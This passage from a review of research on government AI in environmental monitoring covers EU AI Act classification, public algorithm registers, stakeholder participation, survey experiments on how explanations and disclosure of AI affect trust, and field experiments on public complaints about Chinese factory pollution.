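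The Commission defends the closed list as a way to aim safeguards at serious risks without burdening everyone else. That makes more sense for a model that counts geese than for one that can cost a farmer part of a year's income. The Commission can add new uses only within the eight areas, so a separate environmental category would need new legislation. The draft is not binding and could also change. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026), the general part of the same package, only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

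Providers classify their own systems. If a system falls within a listed use but poses no significant risk, the provider can exempt it, but must still document its assessment and register the system. The July amendment simplified the register entry by removing, among other things, the provider's short summary of its grounds. The public can therefore learn that a system is exempt and under which condition, but the provider gives its reasoning only to national authorities that ask for it. Systems outside the list need no entry. Larosa, Calmanti and colleagues (2026), in *Perils and opportunities of AI for public climate services*, argue that self-assessment can't guarantee adequate democratic oversight. They add that the Act is ambiguous about the status of climate services, which supply climate information for decisions. Their paper is informed opinion, based on the literature and on four assessors'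 risk ratings, which often differed.

The Act entitles people to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision that seriously affects them, but only if the system is on the high-risk list. Data protection law fills part of the gap when a decision about a person is fully automated. In 2025 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case about a refused mobile phone contract, that the company had to explain intelligibly how it had used the customer's data, and that handing over a formula was not enough. A farmer could rely on that ruling if a computer cut their payment, but might not be able to if an inspector had properly checked the computer's flag.

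### Public algorithm registers

An algorithm register is a public list of the algorithms a government uses. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened registers in 2020, and the Dutch government opened a national one in December 2022. Entries in the Dutch register describe a system's purpose, legal basis, data, human checks and risks. British departments publish records using a template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Since 2024 government policy, not statute, has required central departments to complete a record for any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly.

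The table below is an invented entry. It fills in the main headings of the British template with facts from the Wisconsin manure trial, which no British register covers.

| Heading | What the entry could contain |
|---|---|
| Name and contact | Winter manure detection trial, with an address for questions |
| Owner and supplier | Wisconsin Department of Natural Resources; Stanford University |
| Description and reasons | Looks for banned winter spreading by large farms, which the department used to learn of mainly from complaints |
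| Human decisions | Office staff check every flag; regional specialists visit fields, talk to farmers and decide whether a farm broke a rule |
| Scale of use | 40,995 images, 533 flags and 123 follow-ups in early 2023 |
| Appeals and review | How a farmer can dispute a ruling |
| Model and data | 1,061 labelled training images; near-daily satellite pictures |
| Performance | Manure at 64 of the 123 sites followed up, and 11 clear violations |
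| Risks | Confusing shrubs, buildings or roads with manure; flagging farms that broke no rule |

An entry like this would be a good starting point for a journalist or a farmers' union. But Brad Krueger would not learn from it that a satellite had flagged his field, and the family with the well would not learn which fields lie upstream. A register describes systems, so people still need separate notice of decisions that affect them.

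The larger problem with registers has been missing entries. In *Focus on AI in Central Government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems at 70 government organisations and found only 5% of them in the national register. The British Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that departments had published 33 records in the UK register by January of that year. Both registers have grown since. No general law required Dutch organisations to register their systems, so a missing entry wasn't necessarily a breach. But people who searched either register at that time couldn't conclude from a missing entry that the government wasn't using a system.

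Agencies that choose which AI systems to list may also start with those least likely to embarrass them. In *Dutch Comfort*, a sceptical reply to a favourable editorial about the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers, Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen warned of "ethics theater". They had studied digital welfare systems, where the disputed algorithms flag people for suspected fraud, and thought that a limited list of municipal tools could make AI look more harmless than it was.

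Much less is known about who reads the entries. Audits count records because they are easy to count. The most likely readers are journalists, researchers and other officials, who would provide the oversight that agency theory describes but do little for people who never hear of the register. Entries also tend to describe systems that officials have already chosen, whereas San Diego's surveillance ordinance gives the city council a vote before the city uses a new technology.

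### What guidance recommends and what developers do

Binding law seldom requires anyone to involve the public in designing a monitoring model. For systems that are not high-risk, the AI Act leaves stakeholder participation to voluntary codes of conduct. Written guidance recommends much more participation. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compares that guidance with what people who build AI do in practice. It covers commercial AI in general and has no environmental focus.

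They collected 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the OECD, UN bodies, governments and campaign groups such as Amnesty International. They left out company guidance because they wanted to compare public-interest advice with commercial practice. They then searched the documents for passages on stakeholder involvement and sorted the reasons given for it into five groups.

| Reason for involving people | Organisations, out of 29 |
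|---|---|
| It shifts decision power towards those affected | 26 |
| It gives developers a better understanding of the setting | 26 |
| It helps them to anticipate risks | 22 |
| It increases public understanding and trust | 16 |
| It lets outsiders scrutinise and monitor the system | 15 |

Trust is the fourth most common reason the documents give, and they generally assert it without testing it. Data & Society, a research institute, writes that "people trust processes they understand and influence". Like the prediction drawn from Arnstein's ladder, this makes influence a condition of trust, so it does not support the idea that an organisation can gain trust without giving up any influence.

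To study practice, the three researchers surveyed 130 AI practitioners online, most of them through a paid research panel, and asked each to describe one system they had worked on. They then interviewed ten of the practitioners for about an hour each. When asked why they involved stakeholders, 58% of survey respondents chose understanding people's needs and 48% making the product easier to use. Only 14% chose increasing public trust, and 11% giving some control to those affected.

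The gap between affecting people and involving them is widest for those who neither buy nor operate the system. Among respondents, 28% thought their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved the public. For affected people who weren't users, the figures were 32% and 11%. In environmental monitoring, inspectors are the users, while farmers and families with wells are affected non-users. A company could test its manure detector carefully with inspectors, call this stakeholder involvement, and be following normal practice.

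Kallina and colleagues also tested whether developers were more likely to involve a group when their system affected it, and found no significant difference. That result is weak, because 4% of 130 is about five people, and a test with so few cases would detect only a very large difference. The low percentages are harder to dismiss, because the researchers recruited people with an advertisement about stakeholder involvement, which probably attracted enthusiasts. They suspect that other developers do even less. However, the sample was mostly male and British and consisted of commercial developers, so public agencies that commission their own monitoring tools may behave differently.

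Developers mostly brought in outsiders to try a prototype (42%) or test its usability (41%), when the system's purpose was already fixed. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's objectives with its users or the people it affected. For a monitoring tool, that would mean asking farmers whether the app is easy to use after someone else has decided that satellites will check their fields.

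The interviews suggest why. Eight of the ten interviewees saw possible conflicts between their employer's commercial interests and what stakeholders might tell them, and seven saw conflicts with the beliefs of managers or colleagues. One had reported serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that management cared only about bad publicity. Many guidance documents hardly address these conflicts and recommend involvement as though developers had not thought of it. The researchers propose legal pressure instead. The 28% of respondents who involved people to meet legal requirements ranked that motive second among their reasons, so a legal duty to involve affected people from the start would probably change behaviour more than further guidance.

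### What makes transparency meaningful

A document can satisfy every disclosure rule and still be useless to the person it concerns. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) sets out three conditions for avoiding this. It is a conceptual paper that draws on earlier research and covers city services such as benefits and parking fines.

**Connected to lived experience.** The information should cover what matters in the recipient's life, in a form they can follow. For an Irish farmer with a red flag, that includes how much money is at stake. Because people differ, a single document will rarely suit everyone.

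Information should be actionable, so that people can use it to contest a decision, hold an official to account, or discover that others are in the same position. The Italian farmers whose steep plots and hedgerows set off alerts can each send in photographs to get their own alerts cleared, but only figures on flags by type of land would show them that the system generally has trouble with hilly land.

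The information must be **technically producible**, meaning the agency can generate it at a reasonable cost and without violating anyone's privacy. The agency can easily attach an image to a letter, but it can't always explain a model's score accurately, and an explanation that only sounds plausible would mislead.

Murray-Rust and colleagues want all three, but most of the disclosures described above meet only some of them. Published code, for instance, is producible but remote from most people's lives. A detailed letter about a flag meets all three well for the farmer but does nothing for the neighbours, who may have to file an Aarhus request and wait a month, during which the manure can reach the stream. Murray-Rust and colleagues favour near-real-time information for this sort of reason.

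The conditions can also conflict. Figures detailed enough to reveal unfair treatment of hill farms may identify individual farmers, especially in a valley with only four of them. Someone has to decide whether revealing the unfairness justifies identifying the farmers, and Indigenous data principles would give much of that decision to the community the data describe. The paper gives no rule for such cases and does not test whether transparency that meets all three conditions makes people trust or use a system more.

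## Survey experiments on disclosing and explaining government AI

Researchers mostly use survey experiments to test whether disclosure and explanation change people's trust in government AI. Their scenarios involve visas, welfare fraud, tax returns, bail and traffic cameras. Hardly any involve the environment, so applying the results to satellites and sensors takes some inference.

### The average effect of transparency

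*Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?* is a meta-analysis of government transparency in general, not AI specifically. Across 436 effect sizes from 49 studies, the average effect of transparency on trust is 0.13. The abstract reports this as "0.13 points" without naming the scale. Meta-analyses commonly use correlations or standardised differences, and 0.13 would be a different size of effect on each.

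If 0.13 is a correlation, variation in transparency is associated with about 1.7% of the variation in trust (0.13 squared). The rest is associated with other things, such as party loyalty or a bad experience at the tax office.

If 0.13 is a standardised difference, it is the gap between two groups' average trust divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. The average person who received the information would then trust the government more than about 55% of the people who didn't, compared with 50% if the information had no effect. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.4, the gap would be about a fifth of a point.

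An effect reported as a standardised difference is roughly twice the number it would be as a correlation. In an experiment with two equal groups, a correlation of 0.13 corresponds to a standardised difference of about 0.26, which is still small. It would put the average informed person ahead of about 60% of the uninformed group.

An environmental agency may see an even smaller effect, because the effect was weaker for transparency delivered by computer and for transparency about how officials make decisions. A web page explaining how flags lead to penalties is both. The 436 effect sizes are also not independent, since there are about nine per study, and results from the same study share its respondents and its mistakes.

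A systematic review in Ripamonti's thesis found that the relationship between transparency and trust also varies with research method, and that observational studies often report a positive one. But people who already trust their government may be more likely to call it open, in which case the correlation is weak evidence of what disclosure would do. Experiments avoid this problem, and their results are less encouraging. For example, the Americans who learned about their information rights trusted government no more than before, or slightly less.

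### Reasons and open code

People seem to demand more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers. In three experiments with about 200 people each, *The Human Black-Box* compared how much transparency respondents wanted from each in decisions such as judging a defendant's risk of reoffending. On a seven-point scale, the average demand was between 5.66 and 5.79 for the algorithm and between 4.73 and 5.43 for the human. In environmental monitoring, a farmer may accept an experienced inspector's unexplained judgment about manure but not an unexplained score from a model.

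*Explaining Why the Computer Says No* tested which form of transparency meets that demand. In one scenario, the government refused a visa application, a decision that leaves officials little discretion. In the other, it suspected someone of welfare fraud, which leaves them a good deal. Explainability increased trust more than accessibility did. People who understood the algorithm's reason also trusted the human decision-maker somewhat more. But the effects were not consistent across the two scenarios, so it is risky to predict what they would be in another, such as a subsidy cut after a satellite check.

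Explanations probably raise trust more than open code does because most people can't read code, though they can still value the fact that somebody else could. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025) repeated the experiment in China in *A Replication of Explaining Why the Computer Says No*. Explanations again raised trust, but accessibility also mattered, and transparency had larger effects where officials had more discretion. A public atlas of replications lists this as the only replication of *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* and records the outcome as mixed.

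An effect that appears in one experiment and not in another is weak evidence that two countries differ, because wording, sampling and chance also make results vary. Culture could still explain some of the difference. Chinese respondents may, for instance, see an opened algorithm as a rarer and therefore stronger sign of good faith.

The finding about discretion could matter more for monitoring. An official checking whether a parcel in Ireland contains the crop on the form has little discretion, while a regional specialist judging a Wisconsin farmer's claim that he spread manure before 1 February has a lot. If the Chinese result holds elsewhere, an agency with little time to write explanations should spend most of it on cases like the Wisconsin one.

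The Dutch police have a tool that assesses reports of online trade fraud, such as fake web shops. Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2021), in *Trust in algorithmic recommendations*, built a mock version and asked participants to report a fraud through it. Everyone received the same recommendation and then decided whether to file the report. In the first experiment, 717 participants were randomly given an explanation of the tool's procedure, the reasons for the recommendation, or both. Any explanation raised trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation, and the kind of explanation made little difference. The second experiment, with 1,005 people, tested an explanation that also told people how to get the result they wanted, and its effect on trust was "limited but real".

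An early report from the ALGOPOL research project (2021) stressed the benefit of giving reasons for the specific decision. The team's later paper, *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025), concludes that any form of explanation increases trust, and suggests that people may be responding to seeing a government make an effort.

The first experiment is good evidence that some explanation is better than none, because that effect was large, but it was too small to rule out modest differences between kinds of explanation. If its 717 participants were divided equally among the three explanations and a group given no explanation, each group had about 180 people. With groups that size, it would detect a gap of 0.13 standard deviations between two kinds of explanation only about one time in four.

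### Whether explanations inform or reassure

If people mainly respond to the effort to explain, an agency with a poor model could gain as much from a well-written letter as an agency with a good model. Deliberative theory predicts otherwise because it assumes people judge the quality of the reasons. The police experiments can't settle this because they compared different kinds of explanation rather than good explanations with bad ones.

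*Explaining Algorithms* (Boulu-Reshef and Louafi, 2026), a large survey experiment, suggests that a non-technical explanation modestly increases people's willingness to let AI systems make decisions, though worries about privacy persist. Adults in nationally representative samples from France, Germany and Italy each rated six systems, in finance, health, public services, employment, online commerce and digital media. The experiment randomly added the explanation to a neutral description.

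They also estimated how the explanations worked. Most of the gain came from people liking the systems better, and a smaller part came from changes in what they believed about the systems. This estimate is less secure than the main result because the researchers could randomise the explanation but not the respondents' attitudes. If it is right, it should worry anyone who wants trust to depend on a system's quality, because learning the facts ought to change beliefs first.

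People may also pay little attention to whether an agency can run its system competently. Schiff, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, asked 4,200 people about AI in policing and varied several factors, including whether the agency had the necessary resources and expertise. This made no difference to the answers, but respondents clearly preferred AI use by a local sheriff to AI use by the FBI. By analogy, people might prefer a county conservation office to a national environment agency even if only the national agency had the staff to check what the AI flagged.

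Disclosing that an agency lacks staff may therefore not lower trust as much as it should. This weakens the argument that an informed public will distinguish good systems from bad ones. Respondents in this experiment had the relevant fact but didn't use it, perhaps because a sentence about resources is less striking than the word "FBI".

Keeping a person involved appears to increase trust in public-sector AI more than explaining its use does. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, by Laux and colleagues, reviews the experiments on this subject. Transparency and giving reasons for using AI generally had only small effects on trust. People trusted AI more when humans stayed in the loop and when the service seemed to have improved. Laux and colleagues warn that these results don't generalise well and depend on the subject. People are likely to trust AI less in emotional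 matters, such as support for parents.

An agency could truthfully reassure farmers that an inspector reviews every flag, but how much this protects them depends on the inspector. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just like I thought'*, found that police officers followed AI recommendations that confirmed what they already thought, and that explanations did not affect their trust. They note that officers who think for themselves can correct a faulty recommendation, but that a fair recommendation may not correct a biased officer. An inspector who behaved this way would dismiss a false flag on a farm he respected but pursue a false flag on a farm he had always suspected.

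Some people object to the system itself, and explaining how it works will not answer their objections. The title of *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) makes this point. The study compared written, visual and combined explanations of predictive policing for retired officers and lay people. Similarly, in environmental monitoring, a farmer may understand the satellite perfectly well and still think the state has no business photographing his land.

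Knowledge doesn't always increase trust either. Among 1,921 people in 20 countries, Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues (2024) found that those who understood statistics better trusted algorithms less with high-stakes decisions, but trusted familiar algorithms more when little was at stake. This is a correlation, but it makes sense, since people who understand how false flags arise when violations are rare have reason to be wary of a letter that says a model is 94.9% accurate.

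### Admitting that AI was involved

Respondents in the explanation experiments already knew that a computer was involved, so the studies compared an algorithm with an explanation to one without. An agency that has quietly used AI to monitor farms for two years has to decide whether to tell the farmers at all, and disclosing it can reduce trust.

In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) report thirteen experiments on disclosing AI use, mostly about ordinary work and none about environmental monitoring. Those disclosing it included supervisors, subordinates, professors, analysts, artists and investment funds. Respondents consistently trusted them less than those who did not disclose it. Neither rewording the disclosure nor making it compulsory removed the effect. The loss of trust was smaller among respondents who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but it didn't disappear.

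However, respondents reacted even worse when a third party exposed the AI use. An agency that sends farmers letters based on satellite images cannot count on keeping its use of AI secret. If a farmers' union or a newspaper might reveal it first, disclosure should be compared with exposure, and disclosure does better.

Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to legitimacy, meaning that people think using AI is not a proper way to do the work. This may apply less to satellite monitoring, because few people think an official should look through 40,995 images by hand, whereas students have a fairly clear idea of how a professor should mark an essay. Trust might still fall at a later step if a farmer learned that software had also drafted the letter accusing him.

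The amount of detail in a disclosure could also matter. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod (2026) had 40 people read news stories on politics and lifestyle. The stories carried no notice about AI, a one-line notice or a detailed one, and varied in how much AI had contributed. Only the detailed notice lowered readers' trust on a questionnaire and their willingness to subscribe. Both notices made readers check the sources more often, especially the detailed one.

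The sample was only forty people, and findings about news readers may not apply to farmers. The source checking is still interesting because it could count as either a loss of trust or the whole purpose of the notice. If a letter about a flag leads a farmer to compare the image date with his own spreading records, the agency has gained something valuable, however he then rates his trust.

### Describing what could go wrong

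Wuttke and colleagues tested how people in Britain respond to descriptions of the benefits and risks of government AI. They recruited 1,201 people from an online panel, matched to the population by sex, age and political affiliation, and analysed 1,198 of them. Each person read three scenarios, on tax returns, welfare applications and bail. In one version, officials did the work. In another, AI did it faster and more cheaply. The other versions repeated this favourable account of AI and added a paragraph on one of the risks in their theory: dependency, contestability or assessability.

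The favourable account raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but also strengthened people's sense that the country was losing control over important decisions. Adding any one of the risks lowered trust below the level for human officials, even though the text still described the benefits. On a seven-point scale, the sense of losing control rose from 4.14 with human officials to between 5.36 and 5.43. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of people who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

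These effects are much larger than the average in the transparency literature. The table's last column gives the share of the comparison group that the average person in the other group would exceed.

| Source | Comparison | Outcome | Difference in standard deviations | Share exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?* | More transparency with less | Trust in government | 0.13, if it is a standardised difference | 55% |
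| Wuttke and colleagues | AI with benefits, against officials | Trust in government | 0.36 | 64% |
| Wuttke and colleagues | AI with benefits, against officials | Sense of losing control | 0.25 | 60% |
| Wuttke and colleagues | AI with benefits and a risk, against officials | Sense of losing control | 0.84 to 0.89 | 80–81% |
| *The Human Black-Box* | Algorithm, against a human | Demand for transparency | 0.36 to 0.73 | 64–77% |

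The risk paragraphs worked as intended in a preliminary test with 301 people, where those who read about dependency agreed much more strongly (by 1.57 points) that the government could no longer function without AI. But the paragraphs describe the harm as having already happened. In the tax scenario on dependency, the government has laid off many of its auditors, the AI has made systematic errors in the returns of self-employed people, and none of the remaining staff can find the cause. The contestability paragraph ends with a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". The scenario with human officials isn't neutral either, since it emphasizes how slow and error-prone they are.

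Such paragraphs suit a test of "failure by success", but we learn much less from them about how people would react to an honest statement of risk. An agency's notice would read more like "the model sometimes mistakes shrubs for manure, and a specialist visits before we decide anything". This experiment doesn't show whether such a sentence would reduce trust, and people could even take it as a sign of candour.

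The experiment separates trust from control, which most others don't. A farm agency that reports how much faster it now pays subsidies may see its trust ratings improve while farmers feel less in control. If the agency asked only about trust, it would miss that loss. Wuttke and colleagues didn't test whether a working appeal would restore the sense of control, but their results make that a natural next test.

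### AI cameras on public roads

As with environmental monitoring, people can't easily opt out of road cameras. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Eyes on the Road*, asked people in China, Europe and the United States to rate three camera systems. In the first, human operators watch the footage. In the second, AI analyses it and officers act on the results. The third also uses facial recognition and shows offenders' faces, names and ID details on roadside screens. The researchers received 720 responses and analysed 601, after removing people who did not finish, lived elsewhere or answered in under two and a half minutes. Everyone rated all three systems, in varying order.

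These are the average acceptance ratings on a seven-point scale, adjusted for age and gender.

| System | China | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human operators | 4.99 | 4.93 | 4.86 |
| AI analysis | 5.04 | 4.00 | 3.74 |
| AI analysis with public display of offenders | 4.77 | 3.01 | 3.18 |

Respondents in Europe, the United States and China accepted ordinary cameras about equally. AI analysis lowered acceptance by about a point in Europe and slightly more in the United States, but did not lower it in China. Europeans and Americans also rated the AI system as less capable than the human operators, so they did not see it as a more capable but intrusive alternative.

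The most relevant ratings here are for transparency, which measured how well participants said they knew a system's purpose, what data it collected, how it would process them and who was responsible. In Europe the average was 4.91 for human operators and 4.25 for AI, and in the United States it was 4.89 and 4.26, although the cameras and the storage of the footage were the same. Mentioning AI was apparently enough to make a system seem less transparent. An environment department that starts analysing its existing satellite images with AI might get the same reaction, even if it publishes as much as before.

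The researchers did not vary the amount of disclosure, so the study can't show whether a better explanation would close the gap. They also could not randomise where people live. They recruited partly by asking participants to pass the survey on, and the age and gender mix differed between regions. People in China may also be less willing to criticise state surveillance in a questionnaire. The standardised differences in the paper are very large, but they appear to measure each gap against the variation within a person's own ratings, which makes them look bigger than those of Wuttke and colleagues.

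The roadside screens are also relevant to environmental disclosure. An agency exposes itself when it publishes how a system works, but publishing the system's flags exposes the people it has caught and those it has wrongly accused. In the hypothetical case of 670 flagged parcels, an online map would mark 490 innocent owners. Neighbours with a polluted well have a strong claim to know about the confirmed cases, which an agency could publish after the inspection. Treating transparency as a single quantity hides the fact that a farmer and his neighbour may want opposite things from it.

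### The missing environmental experiments

Researchers have run hardly any survey experiments on AI environmental monitoring itself. The closest design concerns sensors that count pedestrians in Bamberg, Germany. For *Crowd-counting technology within the Smart City context*, researchers recruited 90 people on the street and randomly gave them one of two explanations, each made of four pictures with short captions. One described how the sensors collect and store data, and the other described their purpose, which was to improve services for pedestrians. The researchers then asked, among other things, whether people thought they understood what the sensors do and why.

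Researchers could repeat this experiment almost unchanged with river sensors or forest microphones. An agency's choice of explanation would matter, because the technical one helps people judge the risk to their privacy and the one about purpose helps them judge whether the project is worthwhile. The Bamberg participants are a poor guide to how farmers would respond, though. Of the 90, 41 were students, as were 161 of the 197 in an accompanying online study. Counting pedestrians also does not lead to fines, as monitoring farms can.

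Experiments with real satellite data have measured other outcomes. *Empowering environmental governance with satellite data*, from the International Growth Centre, a research organisation, describes a randomised pilot that tests how public and private pollution notices affect what regulators do.

A useful survey experiment on monitoring would vary both the accuracy of the system and the detail of the notice. Researchers could write four versions of a notice about a flagged field. In two of them, inspectors confirm nine flags in ten, and in the other two only one in ten. One notice in each pair would give the image, date and rule, while the other would mention only "satellite monitoring". If openness works as it should, the detailed notice would raise trust in the accurate system and have little effect on trust in the inaccurate one, or lower it. An equal rise in trust for both systems would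 mean that the reasons were reassuring people without informing them.

Such work may be scarce partly because it needs so many people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.13 standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 930 people in each group. To detect a difference of that size between the effects for the good system and the bad one, they need about 1,860 people for each of the four letters, or about 7,400 in all. A panel company can supply that many members of the public but would struggle to find that many livestock farmers, so an experiment with the people who receive these letters could detect only larger effects.

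### Reading about a system and living under it

Survey experiments estimate the effect of information on people who take it in, and they can be a small part of the public. Researchers have to make sure that respondents read the scenario. Wuttke and colleagues disabled the "continue" button for 30 seconds on each one, and about 99% of participants could afterwards identify the policy area. Agencies can't make the public read their disclosures in this way. If 5% of farmers read a register entry and it raises their trust by 0.13 standard deviations, average trust among all farmers rises by less than 0.01 standard deviations.

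People also predict their own reactions badly. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *AI, Work & Governance* describes a field experiment on an online labour market in which some workers had an algorithmic manager. Participants in scenario studies had predicted that such workers would be less committed and feel unfairly treated, while employees interviewed in case studies had suggested they would be more motivated and perform better. None of these effects appeared. Farmers who read about satellite checks might therefore fear them more than they would after three uneventful years, or might be unconcerned by a scenario but furious at an actual deduction.

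King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* summarises a study by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv in which more than 1,500 workers received paid tasks from either a human manager or an "AI boss". Working for the algorithm changed workers' job satisfaction and performance, which partly contradicts the Max Planck result, but it didn't change their views on using AI in public policy. Factual information about AI did change those views.

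This suggests that what people read does shape what they think about government AI, which gives some support to research based on scenarios. But a survey of opinions could miss the effects of the system itself. A farmer might still support satellite monitoring in principle after being wrongly flagged twice, yet leave the subsidy scheme because he is tired of sending photographs. Neither experiment put anything comparable to a farm's income at stake, so even these workers had little to lose.

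Answers also depend on what respondents have in mind. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* reports a survey experiment on recruitment with more than 11,000 people in several European countries. Those who thought first about decisions by AI worried more about discrimination by human recruiters, and those who thought first about human discrimination worried less about AI. The comparison in a survey scenario therefore affects the result. Someone who reads about a satellite after a paragraph on overworked inspectors will judge it more kindly than someone who has never thought about inspectors. Outside a survey, farmers compare the satellite with whatever they knew before, which in Wisconsin was mostly a neighbour's complaint and in Ireland may have been a visit from an inspector they liked.

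An experiment with a single scenario can, at best, measure the response to a first letter, whereas trust in an agency builds up over years of phone calls, late payments and appeals. Participants in the British experiment reported how far they trusted their government in a survey that took a median of six and a half minutes. A first false flag that an official clears up politely might improve a farmer's opinion of the scheme, as procedural justice theory suggests, but a fifth might ruin it however good the explanations were.

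The samples also leave out most of the people this kind of monitoring affects. A panel matched to the British population by age, sex and politics will contain very few dairy farmers, and few families who drink from a well below a manured field. The average answer is useful to a minister who wants to know how voters will receive a programme, but the agency running it needs to know how the owner of a steep plot full of hedgerows will respond to his third alert of the summer. So far nobody has asked people like him in an experiment.

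## Field experiments and case comparisons on public involvement

Field experiments and case comparisons track what happens to pollution, forests and official decisions when the public gets involved. Nearly all of this research concerns environmental governance without AI, and very little of it measured trust.

### Complaints about Chinese factories

China's largest industrial polluters have to run automatic monitors that measure what comes out of each chimney and waste pipe. Since 2013, local agencies have had to publish the hourly readings next to the legal limits, so anyone online can see when a plant breaks a limit. By January 2020 the system covered 24,620 plants, which produced more than 75% of the country's industrial emissions. Publication did not stop the violations, and more than 33% of the firms broke a limit in 2019. In *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, Buntaine, Greenstone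 and colleagues (2024) tested whether complaints from the public would do more to stop them.

Before designing the experiment, the researchers talked to regulators and joined a handful of inspections. Almost every large plant already owned the equipment it needed to meet its limits, but firms sometimes switched it off because it uses a lot of energy. Politicians who could influence local regulators' careers often told them, unofficially, not to hurt production. Regulators also knew that a protest could end a career. They therefore did best by ignoring violations until people got angry.

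The experiment ran from May to December 2020. The researchers randomly assigned each plant to one of three groups, which determined how volunteers from environmental charities would respond if the plant broke a limit. The public appeals appeared on Weibo, a Chinese social network much like X.

| Group | Share of plants | What a volunteer did after a violation | Plants breaking a limit on an average day |
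|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1/7 | Nothing | 0.94% |
| Private appeals | 5/7 | Messaged the local regulator, used the government's complaints website or hotline, or phoned the firm | About 0.71% |
| Public appeals | 1/7 | Posted on Weibo and tagged the local regulator | About 0.36% |

Private appeals cut violations by about 24% and public appeals by about 62%. On an average day, about nine in every 1,000 plants broke a limit in the control group, compared with seven in the private group and three or four in the public group. The volunteers used scripts with the same core content and did not say which organisation they belonged to, so the main difference between the two kinds of appeal was who could see them.

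Public appeals also lowered the average concentration of sulphur dioxide in the plants' smoke by 12.2%. In waste water, chemical oxygen demand, a standard measure of organic pollution, fell by 3.7%. Private appeals had much smaller effects on both, and these could be due to chance. Nearly all of the improvement came from plants that had broken a limit in the seven weeks before the experiment. Many of their readings dropped below 40% of the limit, as one would expect if the firms had simply switched the equipment back on.

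### Publishing data and acting on it

Readings from every plant, including those in the control group, were online throughout, and regulators had them too, so publication can't explain the differences between the groups. Regulators learned from a complaint only that someone had noticed the emissions and objected. This fits the narrower version of agency theory, in which disclosure works when citizens have some way to act on what they learn.

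The experiment can't show what publishing achieves by itself, because it had no comparison group of plants with unpublished readings. The volunteers also needed the published data to complain. Publishing may do more in places where nobody had measured pollution before. A study by Jha and La Nauze, cited in the IGC working paper on satellite alerts, found that fine-particle pollution fell in foreign cities after American embassies there began broadcasting live air readings. The embassy cities were not chosen at random, so this is weaker evidence than the Chinese result.

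To find out why public appeals worked better, Buntaine and colleagues hired a company to add about ten likes and shares to half of the Weibo posts, chosen at random. Other posts got fewer than one on average. Regulators replied to about 15.5% of the ordinary posts, and the extra likes and shares raised that by around 6 percentage points. The replies were twice as long, and the chance that the regulator documented an inspection rose by more than 60%. Volunteers' warnings in private messages that they would go to higher officials or a newspaper made no clear difference.

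City environment chiefs in the last three years of their five-year terms, when promotion is closer, responded more strongly to public appeals than chiefs who had just started. That comparison is only suggestive, since the researchers could not randomise officials' career stages. They also checked other explanations and found that firms did not seem to tamper with their monitors more often, and that the posts did not prompt other citizens to complain.

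People who complained in private were probably more likely to get an answer, but less likely to see the pollution fall. The regulators sent 1,161 formal responses to 2,941 private appeals, or about 39%, well above the reply rate for public posts, although the two figures may not count replies in the same way. Under procedural justice theory, a reply should improve a person's opinion of the agency, so measuring trust alone could have favoured private complaints even though they reduced pollution less.

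The regulators evidently could not tell purchased likes from likes given by angry residents, or did not try to. This makes purchased likes useful to a charity with a small budget, and equally useful to a firm that wants inspectors to visit its competitor.

Regulators might also have moved inspectors towards the plants that drew complaints and neglected the rest. To check, the researchers assigned 95% of plants to the two appeal groups in some cities and 70% in others. Control plants broke limits about as often in both sets of cities, and sulphur dioxide in the outdoor air was about 3.5% lower in the 95% cities. That difference is only marginally significant, but it is the opposite of what a simple shift of attention would produce.

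Each appeal took a volunteer less than five minutes. Buntaine and colleagues estimate that publicly appealing against every violation in China would take about 170,000 yuan of labour a year and prevent pollution worth at least 360 million yuan, valued at the official levies. They leave out what firms would pay to comply and assume that every public appeal would work as well as these did. That assumption seems optimistic, since a critical post worries an official partly because it is unusual, and only one plant in seven could receive one in the experiment.

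The study did not measure trust. The researchers collected no data about individual people, so two American ethics boards decided that it did not count as research on human subjects. Nobody asked the residents near these plants whether they thought better of their regulator afterwards, or even whether they had noticed.

### Satellite alerts on social media

Many countries have no such network of monitors, and Michael Greenstone and others from the Chinese experiment want to know whether satellites could be used instead. According to the IGC working paper of December 2025, the team has posted public alerts on X in Chiang Mai, Guatemala City, Kanpur, Kigali and Kolkata as part of a pilot, the IGC project on pollution notices, but has not yet measured any effect on regulators or pollution.

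The alerts report each city's daily level of fine particles, from a European forecasting service that combines satellite observations with a physical model of the atmosphere. The project uses AI to classify X users rather than to forecast pollution. The team mapped which local users follow and repost one another, picked out the most influential, and had a language model sort them into types such as journalists, officials and activists. The model scored 0.80 out of 1 when tested against human labels. When pollution spikes, the account tags a random selection of these people. The team also randomly varies the post's language, the type of message and whether it includes a chart.

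Over three months the accounts sent 425 alerts, which drew about 69,600 views. Roughly 53,000 of those views came from two posts that the team paid X to promote. The other 423 averaged about 39 views each, and almost nobody replied to them. The team partly blames X's algorithm, which penalises repetitive posts such as daily pollution readings.

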